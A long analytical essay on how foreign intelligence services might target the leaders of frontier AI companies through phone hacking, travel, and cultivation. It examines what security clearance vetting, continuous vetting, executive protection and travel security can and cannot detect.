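An attacker who controls the phone network can spy on someone without infecting their phone. By late 2024, investigators had found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into American phone carriers. Bastille's *iVerify Security Research iPhone Hacks* (2025) says the group breached at least nine carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and that the targets included members of both 2024 presidential campaigns. The US government said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and, for a smaller number of people, private communications.

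Call records show who phoned whom, when and for how long. If a finance chief starts speaking every day to a bank, a law firm and a rival's finance chief, the records alone suggest a merger. Encrypted calling apps protect against much of this, because the carrier cannot hear the conversation and usually cannot see whom the person is calling. But they only work if the other person uses one too, and the carrier can still tell roughly where the phone is.

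Salt Typhoon's known targets worked mostly in politics and government, and there is no public evidence that the group listened to an AI company's leaders. But those leaders use the same carriers and talk to officials whom the group targeted.

### Hardening a phone and examining it afterwards

The simplest defence is to install updates promptly. DarkSword attacks iPhone software versions 18.4 to 18.7, and Coruna attacks older ones, so neither works on an up-to-date phone. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) describes another campaign, reported by the security company Sekoia in November, in which every flaw used already had a fix. Updates cannot stop an attack through a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, and the most capable intelligence services are the most likely to know of one.

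Apple's Lockdown Mode is meant for that problem. It limits features that attackers often exploit by blocking most kinds of message attachment, restricting some web technologies, and stopping video calls from strangers and wired connections to a locked phone. It causes some inconvenience, such as web pages that don't display properly. Espósito (2026) points out in *iPhone Lockdown Mode* that most people are unlikely targets of the attacks it is designed for. The leaders of a frontier AI developer are among the few with good reason to use it, as are their assistants, whose phones are often in the same room.

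Lockdown Mode has a good record. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device with the mode turned on. Amnesty's security lab had seen none either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Both statements cover only detected attacks, and an attacker able to defeat Lockdown Mode might also be good at avoiding detection.

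On November 3, the research team Calif posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that the team's changes to the phone survived a software update. By November 8, Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded, so outsiders could not tell whether the attack works remotely or requires physical access to the phone. Lockdown Mode still makes attacks harder, but it would be unwise to rely on it when discussing secrets near a phone.

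Detecting an infection is much harder than preventing one. Apple warns people when it believes they have been targeted with commercial spyware. In October it warned users in 110 countries, but it did not say whether the attacks had succeeded. Owners of phones infected with DarkSword and Coruna received no warning, according to iVerify. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* adds that people should not erase a phone they suspect is infected, because doing so can destroy the evidence.

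Investigators often examine a device too late to find spyware. Some spyware deletes its own traces, and Parker describes attack servers that send nothing to computers that look like an investigator's. An examination that finds nothing is therefore only modestly reassuring. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a leader's phone was infected, and an examination would detect half of infections and never raise a false alarm, a clean result still leaves about a 5% chance of infection (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The same problem would affect any attempt now to find out what happened to Jensen Huang's devices in Shanghai in 2024.

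### What travel adds

When a leader travels to a foreign intelligence service's own country, the service can use the border, the hotel and the phone network, rather than having to reach the leader from a distance or send someone. It also knows who is coming, because a visa application typically gives the traveller's employer, dates and purpose. Lying on the application is risky because, under rules that took effect in September 2026, China can bar foreigners for one to five years for giving false information, according to *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026).

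Border officers in many countries can inspect a traveller's phone. US officers do this without a warrant, and Chinese rules from 2024 set out how state security officers may inspect electronic devices. A leader who refuses may miss the meeting they travelled for. If an officer takes the phone into another room for twenty minutes, the leader has no reliable way to find out what the officer did to it.

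A hotel stay poses the same problem for longer. The classic case is DarkHotel, an espionage campaign that had run for at least four years when the Russian security company Kaspersky (2014) described it. Its targets included chief executives, senior vice-presidents, sales directors and heads of research visiting Asia on business. The attackers broke into the networks of luxury hotels, so they could recognise a target who logged in to the Wi-Fi with a surname and room number. They then offered the target a fake update for a common program, which installed software that recorded keystrokes and looked for saved passwords.

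The attackers never returned to the same target, and they removed their tools from the hotel's network afterwards. Kaspersky found a clue in the code that suggested a Korean speaker but did not establish who was behind the campaign. The group also spread malicious software indiscriminately, so its thousands of infections did not all involve executives. The hotel Wi-Fi attack would work less well today because devices check updates more strictly and most web traffic is encrypted. But hotel staff still know which guest is in which room, and an intelligence service that can get their help can target a guest without using the Wi-Fi.

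Spies can also eavesdrop on travelers without touching their devices. Peter Warmka, the former CIA officer, told Sataua that his training for executives covers eavesdropping in hotel rooms and on the way to meetings, as well as interpreters who may work for intelligence services. An interpreter supplied by the host hears both sides, including remarks colleagues make to each other between questions. A leader who doesn't speak the language also can't check the translation.

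Eavesdropping on travelling executives matters most during a negotiation. Suppose an AI company asks a foreign government to put $10 billion into a data centre but would accept $7 billion. The chief executive calls the finance chief from the hotel to confirm the lower figure. If the government is listening, it can offer $7 billion the next morning and save $3 billion. The company may think the government simply bargained hard and never suspect that the call was overheard.

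### The Gulf in 2025 and Beijing in 2026

The host of such a trip may also be an investor, a customer and a regulator. In May 2025, Jensen Huang and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among the American business leaders in Riyadh during President Trump's visit. Nvidia agreed to sell chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Later that month, OpenAI announced a data centre project in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and chaired MGX, a state-backed fund that had invested in OpenAI.

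No public evidence suggests that anyone spied on these executives or their devices. The exposure comes from hosts who hold both commercial and security roles. In the Emirati case, the person with good commercial reasons to ask about a company's plans also held a senior security post. A company can't avoid this by refusing to meet suspicious people, because the host is the person the leader came to see.

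The Beijing trip in May 2026 shows how little time there can be to prepare. Semafor reported that Huang was not going to join Trump's delegation until the president phoned him on the morning of departure. Huang flew to Alaska to meet Air Force One and boarded with a backpack. Its contents are not public, and there is no public evidence of a compromise. But a security team that learns of a trip to China on the day of departure has only hours to arrange clean devices and a briefing.

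Nvidia also had a great deal to gain in Beijing. Huang had said that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from around 90% to zero, and he valued that market at $50 billion. Nvidia could return only with a product that the US and Chinese governments both approved. Knowing what Huang would concede to get back in could have been worth more to the Chinese government than a technical document.

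### China's restrictions on its own AI leaders

China has the same worry about its own people. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), the authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. In 2018, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. GZERO Media (2025) described the instruction as a warning from officials in several technology hubs, not a formal ban. Those who did travel had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities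 Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

The restrictions have since tightened. By May 2026, some senior AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that these rules are not a total ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

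These accounts rely mostly on anonymous sources, but the exit rules that took effect on September 15 are public. They allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that could endanger its industrial or technological security.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the Chinese government cannot be restricting the company's staff mainly to keep those weights secret. It seems to value what the staff know and could tell others, and a foreign service might pursue a leader who has never opened the weights for the same reason. However, the restrictions cover researchers as well as executives, so they don't show that China considers leaders the more valuable of the two.

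Espionage is also only part of the reason for these travel rules. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that officials grew more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo. Rules that require approval for a family holiday seem at least partly meant to make sure people come home. But they may also give ambitious young researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

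## What government vetting of a leader can detect

The United States does not control its AI leaders' travel as China does, but it has long used security clearances to decide whom to trust with secrets, and any scheme for vetting AI leaders would probably borrow from that system. A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information, whose disclosure could damage national security. The weights of a commercial model are not normally classified, so a leader can run an AI company without a clearance, and having one does not give a leader permission to access the weights.

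### From sponsorship to a decision

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. An agency must sponsor the person for a job that requires classified access, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit, Annex IV*, a guide that RAND researchers wrote for the US government (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). The person must also be a US citizen, although non-citizens can sometimes get limited access. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must also sponsor the company, which must need classified information for government work, according to *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A developer with no such work normally can't have its finance chief cleared just to find out whether she is a risk.

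The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire. Standard Form 86, long used for clearances, asks about debts, arrests, drug use, foreign travel in the past seven years, and foreigners to whom the applicant has close ties of affection, influence or obligation. An engineer a few years out of university might list two or three such people. A chief executive who raises money in the Gulf and buys chips from Asia might have to consider hundreds and decide which count as close. Senator Marco Rubio made a similar point at a March 2023 hearing, saying it was probably easier to hire a 23-year-old, who has not "traveled the whole planet", than a 55-year-old from the private sector (transcript in Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2024).

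Completed forms are also valuable to foreign spies, because they list a person's debts, relationships and past mistakes. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records covering 21.5 million people. If stolen, a leader's questionnaire would help a foreign intelligence service assess that leader for recruitment.

After an initial screening, which can lead to a temporary clearance, an investigator checks the applicant's answers against records and also interviews the applicant and people who know them. A separate official, the adjudicator, then decides whether to grant the clearance, using 13 published guidelines. Several cover ways an intelligence service might gain leverage over a leader: foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, sexual behaviour, personal conduct and outside activities. The adjudicator is supposed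 to weigh the person's whole history instead of rejecting them for one bad fact.

If a policy chief were having an affair, the adjudicator would ask whether somebody could use it to put pressure on her. Voluntary disclosure and a lack of potential for coercion both count in the applicant's favour, so an affair that she reports and that her husband knows about is much less of a problem than one she leaves off the form. Vetting can therefore remove a blackmailer's leverage while the leader stays in her job.

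A favourable decision means that the adjudicator found the person loyal, reliable and discreet enough on the available information. It doesn't establish that the person has no connection with a foreign service, because investigators don't put applicants under surveillance. The check has become faster. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background investigations, described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's account of the time saved. Faster checks make it more practical to vet a new director before the first board meeting, but they don't make a hidden relationship easier to find.

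### Continuous vetting and the duty to report

The government used to investigate people once and review them about five years later, whatever happened in between. Mark Warner, then the Senate committee's chairman, recalled that the system had a backlog of 725,000 cases in 2015 and took over two years to grant a top-secret clearance. By the 2023 hearing, the government had enrolled its whole national security workforce in continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and other records for problems between formal reviews.

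Continuous vetting works well for events that leave a record. An arrest, a bankruptcy or a large unexplained payment can bring a cleared person to an official's attention within days. But most of what a cultivated leader does goes unrecorded, such as when a director introduces a friend to the head of computing or a finance chief confirms a guess about chip orders. Sudden spending is also a poorer signal for leaders than for civil servants, because a founder who buys an expensive house in cash has probably just sold some shares.

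Reporting duties cover some of what records miss. According to the Federal Register (2020), cleared contractor staff must report foreign travel and foreign contacts, and the responsible agencies analyse the reports for possible threats. The underlying directive requires them to report continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, as well as any contact with a suspected foreign spy. DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule* gave companies working with the Defense Department up to 18 months to start reporting cleared staff's unofficial foreign trips and getting them approved in advance.

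Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, the company must also tell the government about attempts to elicit information from a cleared employee and about any contact suggesting that a foreign service may be targeting one. It must report adverse information about cleared employees too, but not rumour or innuendo. That restriction is fair to employees, but it could exclude early evidence that someone is cultivating a chief executive, which may be only an assistant's remark that he has a new friend who asks a lot of questions.

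All of this depends on people knowing that the rules apply to them. A duty to report is of little use when a leader, like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, cannot recall whether he holds an active clearance.

### Which leaders must hold a clearance

When an AI company takes on classified work, the government vets its management as well as the staff who will do the work. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* (Title 32, Part 117 of the federal regulations) requires three officials to hold a clearance at the same level as the company's: the senior management official, who is accountable for the whole operation; the facility security officer; and the official in charge of the insider threat programme. One employee can fill more than one of these posts.

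Key management personnel also include anyone with a majority stake and any other official who can influence, even indirectly, how the company operates or carries out classified contracts. A finance chief clearly fits, and an outside director usually would. For each of these people, the government can either require a clearance or let the company formally exclude them from classified information.

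To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution affirming that the named person will not need or have classified information and can be kept away from it. The resolution also affirms that the person's position would not let them "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts". The company sends the government a copy. Companies use the procedure often enough that DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2020) includes model resolutions for excluding particular directors and officers. They usually exclude people for convenience rather than out of distrust, because a director who attends four meetings a year has little reason to go through an investigation for contracts she will never discuss.

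The handbook also has a model resolution for excluding an entire parent company. The government processes a parent and its subsidiary separately, so an AI company could put its classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared president. If the government agreed to exclude the parent, the chief executive of the whole group might not need a clearance. A chief executive who does need one may still be able to start work before getting it. When a company changes its leadership, the board can exclude the new senior official during the investigation, as long as a cleared employee takes over the classified duties.

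### What an excluded leader can still do

A developer with one classified contract might have a cleared chief executive and security chief, and a board resolution that excludes the finance chief, the policy chief and five outside directors from classified information and the contract. No government investigator would have asked the finance chief about her debts or her foreign friends. In a single month, she could halve the hiring budget for the team that monitors the weights and approve a faster data connection for a commercial partner. She would still have complied fully with the resolution, because neither decision involves classified information or the contract.

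The resolution does not limit an excluded leader's general authority over budgets, staff or security exceptions. The rule has this gap because it exists to protect classified information, which does not include the weights of a commercial model. An agency could read the words "policies or practices" strictly and argue that a finance chief who can underfund the security team can also harm classified contracts. That argument would be strong if one team protected both the classified systems and the weights, but weak if the classified work had its own building, network and staff, as it usually does.

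Excluded leaders also fall outside most of the continuing checks. The duties to report suspicious contacts and adverse information apply to cleared employees. A company with classified work must run an insider threat programme, but the eCFR defines an "insider" as cleared contractor personnel, so the programme does not have to cover a director without a clearance. The company must still tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of its locations, whoever is involved, but it can do so only after somebody has noticed something.

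Some AI leaders have been through government vetting for other reasons. Constantin notes that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, an undated job advertisement, describes a team that ensures employees have the clearances needed to support classified programmes. So the company's clearances follow its government contracts, and the advertisement gives no sign that anyone uses them to vet leaders because they are leaders.

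### The June 2026 offer of help

The government has said it may help AI companies with vetting that isn't tied to classified contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with "personnel vetting", shared threat intelligence and better security at data centres.

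This commitment is modest because companies can decline, and agencies can set up a partnership that involves no vetting. The memorandum does not mention executives, directors or any other group of staff. It gave the agencies 120 days, until October 3, 2026. No public report appears to show that any agency had provided vetting help by early December.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Agencies could help quietly, and the administration has kept other dealings with AI companies out of view. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the government had still not released its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The White House published an accord on September 29, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump,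 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. Closer board oversight of security may catch a leader's bad decision, but it does not vet the board members themselves.

Most discussion of vetting since June has been about technical staff, particularly foreign ones. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models for users worldwide and for its own foreign employees until the department lifted the restriction on June 30. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July, argued that better vetting would let foreign researchers keep their jobs.

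The article proposes more thorough checks for people with more sensitive access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests involving dangerous weapons would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting. A finance chief with no access to the models would probably get the lightest check. ClearanceJobs describes a similar approach in its article on an AI security "playbook" that Congress wanted the government to write. The measures include clearance decisions, and ClearanceJobs envisions engineers and data scientists with clearances.

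Scaling checks to potential harm is sensible and could extend them to leaders. A chief executive who can approve a security exception alone can cause much the same harm as an engineer who can move the weights, so a scheme based on harm should treat them alike. But the test for foreign contacts would need adjusting. One existing export rule looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their nationals and business ties there. That combination is unusual for an engineer but may be routine for the head of a global chip or AI company.

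Government help could let companies vet a leader without having to offer that person a copy of sensitive findings. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character, state law requires the employer to disclose what the inquiry covers, get the person's written permission and offer them a copy of the report. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

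A recommendation about an engineer could go to the security team, but one about a chief executive would have to go to the board, and the directors would have to decide whether to remove the executive without knowing the reasons for the recommendation. They might also wonder about the government's motives. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency with whom he had fallen out, and ordered clearances suspended at the security company where Krebs worked. An AI company that disagrees with the government could reasonably worry about letting officials decide who is fit to lead it.

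### Spies who had passed the checks

A clearance is far from a guarantee against spying. In Katherine Herbig's study of Americans caught spying, 37% of the post-1990 spies held no clearance. The other 63% or so presumably did, which means the government had investigated them and decided to trust them.

This is not a failure rate, because nearly everyone who handles government secrets has a clearance, so most people who steal those secrets will have one too, however good the checks are. The figures also leave out people who would have become spies but gave up on applying or were turned away. The 37% may be more relevant to AI companies, because those known spies, like an excluded director, lacked the status that brings someone into the vetting system.

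Many of the best-known spies started spying years after their first check. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in the 1960s and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and approached Soviet intelligence three years later. Investigators could not have found these crimes when the men were hired, though they might have noticed weaknesses of character. Ames later paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary, and continuous vetting might now catch a purchase like that.

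Vetting can catch a person whom a foreign service has already recruited, but it can also miss one for years. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she stayed there until her arrest in 2001. Glenn Shriver, a young American, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and then applied to the CIA. He hid the contacts on his questionnaire and in interviews, but the agency found out before hiring him, and in 2011 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. These cases are too few and too famous to show how often vetting succeeds or fails.

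### What a polygraph would add

A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while a person answers questions. Walsh and colleagues say that most agencies do not use polygraphs for clearances, though some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do. A polygraph might seem a natural extra check for AI company leaders because of their importance.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, found that polygraph tests about specific incidents could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about. The council gave an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported for screening. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail about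 1,600 innocent people. If the examiners set the threshold so that only about 40 innocent people failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the prospect of a test might deter some people and lead others to confess. Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow. A leader who was an unwitting source could also pass, by answering every question about espionage truthfully.

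### False alarms among 1,000 leaders

The problem the council described arises with any check for something rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 leaders are already compromised, and a government check catches 60% of compromised leaders and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones for company leaders.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
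| Compromised | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Not compromised | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| Total | about 53 | about 947 | 1,000 |

Only 3 of the 53 flagged leaders are compromised, or about 1 in 18. A board that dismissed everyone with a flag would lose about 17 innocent leaders for every compromised one it removed. The check is still informative, because a leader who passes has about a 1 in 470 chance of being compromised, compared with 1 in 200 before the check.

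A flag is best used to decide whom to investigate further. If a second, more thorough inquiry catches 80% of the compromised leaders who reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 5 people will remain under suspicion, roughly half of them compromised. Together, the two checks would catch an average of 2.4 of the original 5 compromised leaders. The inquiry would also burden the 50 innocent leaders who go through it. A company can move an engineer to other work for a month without anyone noticing, but it can't easily do that with a finance chief, and a leak about an inquiry could move the share price.

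The results depend heavily on how common compromise is. If only 1 leader in 1,000 were compromised, the same first check would have a 60% chance of catching that leader and would still wrongly flag about 50 others. The true rate of compromise could be even lower.

### Leaders compromised after they take office

A check at entry also misses leaders who are compromised later. Suppose again that 0.5% of 1,000 leaders are compromised when they take up their posts, and that another 1% become compromised each year after that. After five years there have been about 5 + (5 × 10) = 55 cases. Even an entry check that never missed a case would find only the first 5, or 9% of the total. A check with the 60% detection rate from the previous example would find 3, or about 5%.

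A lower yearly rate would change the conclusion. At 0.1% a year, only 5 new cases would arise in five years, so half of the total would have been present at entry. But there are reasons to expect most cases among leaders to arise later. A spy service usually pursues leaders because of the posts they hold, so the serious effort begins after appointment. Many founders also took charge before their companies were worth spying on.

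Continuous vetting can detect some of the later cases. If it detected one in five of them, it would add 10 to the 3 that the entry check found, for a total of 13 of 55, or 24%. One in five may be too high an estimate for rich people with complicated finances who travel constantly. Detecting the rest would depend on leaders reporting their own contacts, colleagues speaking up, or the government learning of a case through its spying abroad.

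### Deterrence, reports and classified warnings

Much of vetting's effect is deterrence, which a count of the people caught would miss. Someone who intends to help a foreign service has to lie on a form where lying is a crime, to a government that may already know the truth. Shriver's Chinese contacts paid him to seek a job in the US government and got nothing for their money. A service might decide that a leader about to be investigated is too risky to recruit. But vetting does not deter a leader who doesn't realize that a new friend works for a foreign service, and a service that avoids a cleared chief executive can turn to an excluded director at the same company.

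Reporting duties could help an unwitting leader more than the investigation does. A rule that covers every close foreign contact lets a chief executive mention a new acquaintance without accusing anyone. The government can also compare reports from different companies, which no company can do. An analyst could then notice that the same consultant has befriended leaders at three AI developers, even if each company saw only a pleasant, well-informed person.

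The most distinctive benefit of a clearance is that the government can share secrets with its holder. Officials can warn any executive that spies attend conferences, but a warning that a particular investor works for China's Ministry of State Security may rest on an intercepted call or a source in Beijing. Officials will be far more reluctant to give that warning to someone without a clearance. Cleared companies need this information because their senior management official has to make decisions based on classified threat reports.

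The government can sometimes warn a leader who lacks a full clearance. The FBI can describe a threat without revealing how it knows about it. The Department of Homeland Security also runs a separate classified programme for companies that operate critical infrastructure. That programme could be a better model for AI leaders than the contractor rules, because it exists to share information about threats and does not depend on a classified contract. The government would still have to treat AI developers as infrastructure worth warning.

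Classified warnings are hard to act on because the person who receives one usually cannot repeat it. If officials tell a cleared chief executive that the business partner of a director excluded from classified access is a foreign agent, he cannot tell the director or the rest of the board. He must find another reason to keep the director away from sensitive decisions. If the warning concerns the chief executive himself, officials need another cleared person at the company who can restrain him, but the security chief, who normally fills that role, works for him. Officials may also withhold a warning while they watch a suspected agent.

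## Executive protection, travel security and counterintelligence programmes

A company can guard its leaders' homes, manage their phones, prepare them for trips abroad and check the people who want to meet them, all without a classified contract or security clearances. Some of these measures protect against violence and others against spying, and most of the spending that companies disclose is on protection against violence.

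### Guards and home security

In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan. About 38% of S&P 500 companies paid for some executives' security in 2025, up from 28% in 2023, according to an early count by the data firm Equilar (cited in Tuddenham, *Bodyguards aren't enough*, 2026).

AI leaders also face physical threats. Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, reports that a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that advocated killing AI executives and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty. Days later, another man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed".

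Guards and alarms also offer some protection against spies, by making it harder to steal a laptop from a leader's study or hide a microphone there. Michael Evanoff, a former head of diplomatic security at the State Department who now works for the security company Verkada, told Tuddenham that many adversaries see a home as an easier target than an office. He also advises leaders to vary their routines. This hinders both attackers and intelligence officers who want to stage a chance meeting with a chief executive, for example at a café the executive visits every Tuesday.

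Guards mainly watch for weapons and intruders, so they may not treat a dinner guest the leader has invited as a threat. Nvidia spent $3.5 million on protecting Jensen Huang in 2024 and nearly $4 million in its 2026 fiscal year, but its board did not learn of his relationship with Alice Huang through the company's controls. It is not publicly known what his guards saw or whether anyone had told them to report it.

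This protection takes away much of a leader's privacy. Guards and drivers know whom the leader meets and when, and cameras at home record the family and their visitors. A leader who wants a private evening has a reason to send the guards away, perhaps when a spy service would most like them gone. The guards are also worth recruiting, because everyone on a chief executive's protection team knows the executive's movements.

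### What the spending figures include

Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on personal security for its chief executive in 2025, more than four times his salary. The figures come from the company's filing for its stock market listing, and Dina (2026) checked them against it in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. An outside firm had studied the risks to him and to his sister Daniela, the company's president, and the board found "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". In 2026 Anthropic extended the services to its finance chief, Krishna Rao, at a cost it has not disclosed.

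Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, breaks down the costs for several executives.

| Leader | Period | Disclosed spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | $2.75 million, plus $97,055 for private flights | Guards, home surveillance, cars with drivers |
| Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic | 2025 | $1.29 million | Guards, home security, transport |
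| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | 2025 | $8.5 million, plus a $14 million allowance and $2.5 million for private flights | Security at his homes and on personal trips; the allowance also covers his family |
| Javier Olivan, operating chief of Meta | 2025 | $1.03 million, plus $0.91 million towards his tax on the benefit | Personal security services |
| Susan Li, finance chief of Meta | 2025 | $35,261, plus $39,207 towards her tax on the benefit | Personal security services |

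These amounts appear in the companies' pay disclosures because US rules treat much personal security as a benefit to the executive. Zuckerberg's $8.5 million covers his homes and personal travel, but not what Meta spends to protect him at work. The disclosures also omit the cost of managing leaders' phones and employing counterintelligence staff, who protect the whole company.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla disclosed only $500,000 for protecting Elon Musk in 2024, which industry experts called a small part of the true cost because he has his own security companies. Apple's spending on Tim Cook's security fell from $2.4 million in 2023 to $1.4 million in 2024. Such costs also depend on how much a leader travels, so the drop does not show that Cook was in less danger.

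Meta's figures suggest that security spending depends on fame and specific threats. Including the allowance, the company spent more than 600 times as much on Zuckerberg's security as on Li's, before tax payments. That may be sensible protection against violence, since far more people have heard of him, but a finance chief's knowledge of chip orders is just as valuable to a spy service if she is not well known.

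### Managed devices and accounts

A company controls the settings and software on a managed device. It can require hardware keys, enforce phone settings that make spyware harder to install, and erase a lost phone remotely. It can also keep copies of work messages, which would have helped Nvidia's investigators, since Jensen Huang testified that he routinely deleted his.

The leader gives up some choice of apps on a managed work phone and will probably want a second phone for private life, because the company may be able to see what is on the first. Managing the work phone doesn't protect conversations on the private one. If the rules are too strict, a busy leader will do more business on the private phone.

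### Before, during and after a trip

Trip approval gives the security team time to prepare. According to Evanoff, once a chief executive's schedule is set, the team should check who is hosting each event, what each meeting will involve and whether any recent complaints about the leader or company are cause for concern. The team could approve most leaders' trips itself, but the board's chair would be better placed to approve the chief executive's, because the security team may not feel able to refuse them.

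Travel security rules make it harder to travel at short notice. A rule requiring two weeks' notice would have been useless when President Trump phoned Jensen Huang on the morning of the flight to Beijing. A company can prepare for such trips by keeping clean devices packed and a short briefing ready for each high-risk country.

For trips to countries with a history of corporate espionage, Evanoff recommends loan laptops and phones that hold no personal or proprietary information. The company loads only what the trip requires, then takes the devices back to examine and erase them. A border officer who copies a loan phone might get a week of messages instead of five years' worth, and the leader will not carry any spyware on it into the next board meeting.

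A loan phone can still pick up every conversation during the trip. If the leader opens their usual mailbox on the loan laptop, anyone who controls the laptop can read the mail that was supposed to stay at home. A separate travel account that receives only messages about the trip avoids this. The leader has to manage for several days without their usual contacts, notes and photographs, and will be tempted to bring their own phone as well to call the family, which could undo most of the benefit of using loan devices.

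Evanoff also says that international travel now calls for a counterintelligence briefing before departure on what executives may disclose. More specific briefings are more useful. An instruction such as "do not discuss our lowest price by phone from the hotel" is easier to remember and follow than "be careful what you say", and it would protect a negotiation worth billions of dollars.

A debriefing after a trip can catch things that seemed harmless at the time. The debriefer asks the leader whom they met, which questions kept coming up and whether any device was out of sight. Elicitation is hard to notice in a single conversation, but if three colleagues return from the same conference and each remembers a friendly stranger asking when the new data centre will open, the security team has reason to investigate.

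If each briefing takes an hour and each debriefing half an hour, a leader who makes 20 trips a year will spend 30 hours on them, or most of a working week. The embarrassment of debriefings may be a greater burden than the time, because an honest account of a trip could include who was with the leader in the hotel bar or in their room.

### Checks on business contacts

*OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026) reported that pranksters posing as a Ukrainian official had talked to OpenAI's top national security officials, who said they wanted to expand their offensive military AI. Spies could have used the same trick.

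The callback check that exposes a fake email should also stop most impostors of this kind, and it takes an assistant only a few minutes. A video call is not a substitute. Evanoff says people in controlled settings correctly identify live video fakes only about half the time.

More important contacts justify more thorough vetting. For a new investor, the company could spend a few hours finding out who owns the investor's firm and whether any government is investigating it. For someone who will see the chief executive every month, it could pay an outside firm for a full background check, which might take days.

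But these checks are much better at exposing false identities than real people who secretly work for a government. Alice Huang was a real executive at a real customer, so an identity check would have raised no concern. Nvidia's own files on Megaspeed would have been more useful, but only to a security team that knew about the relationship.

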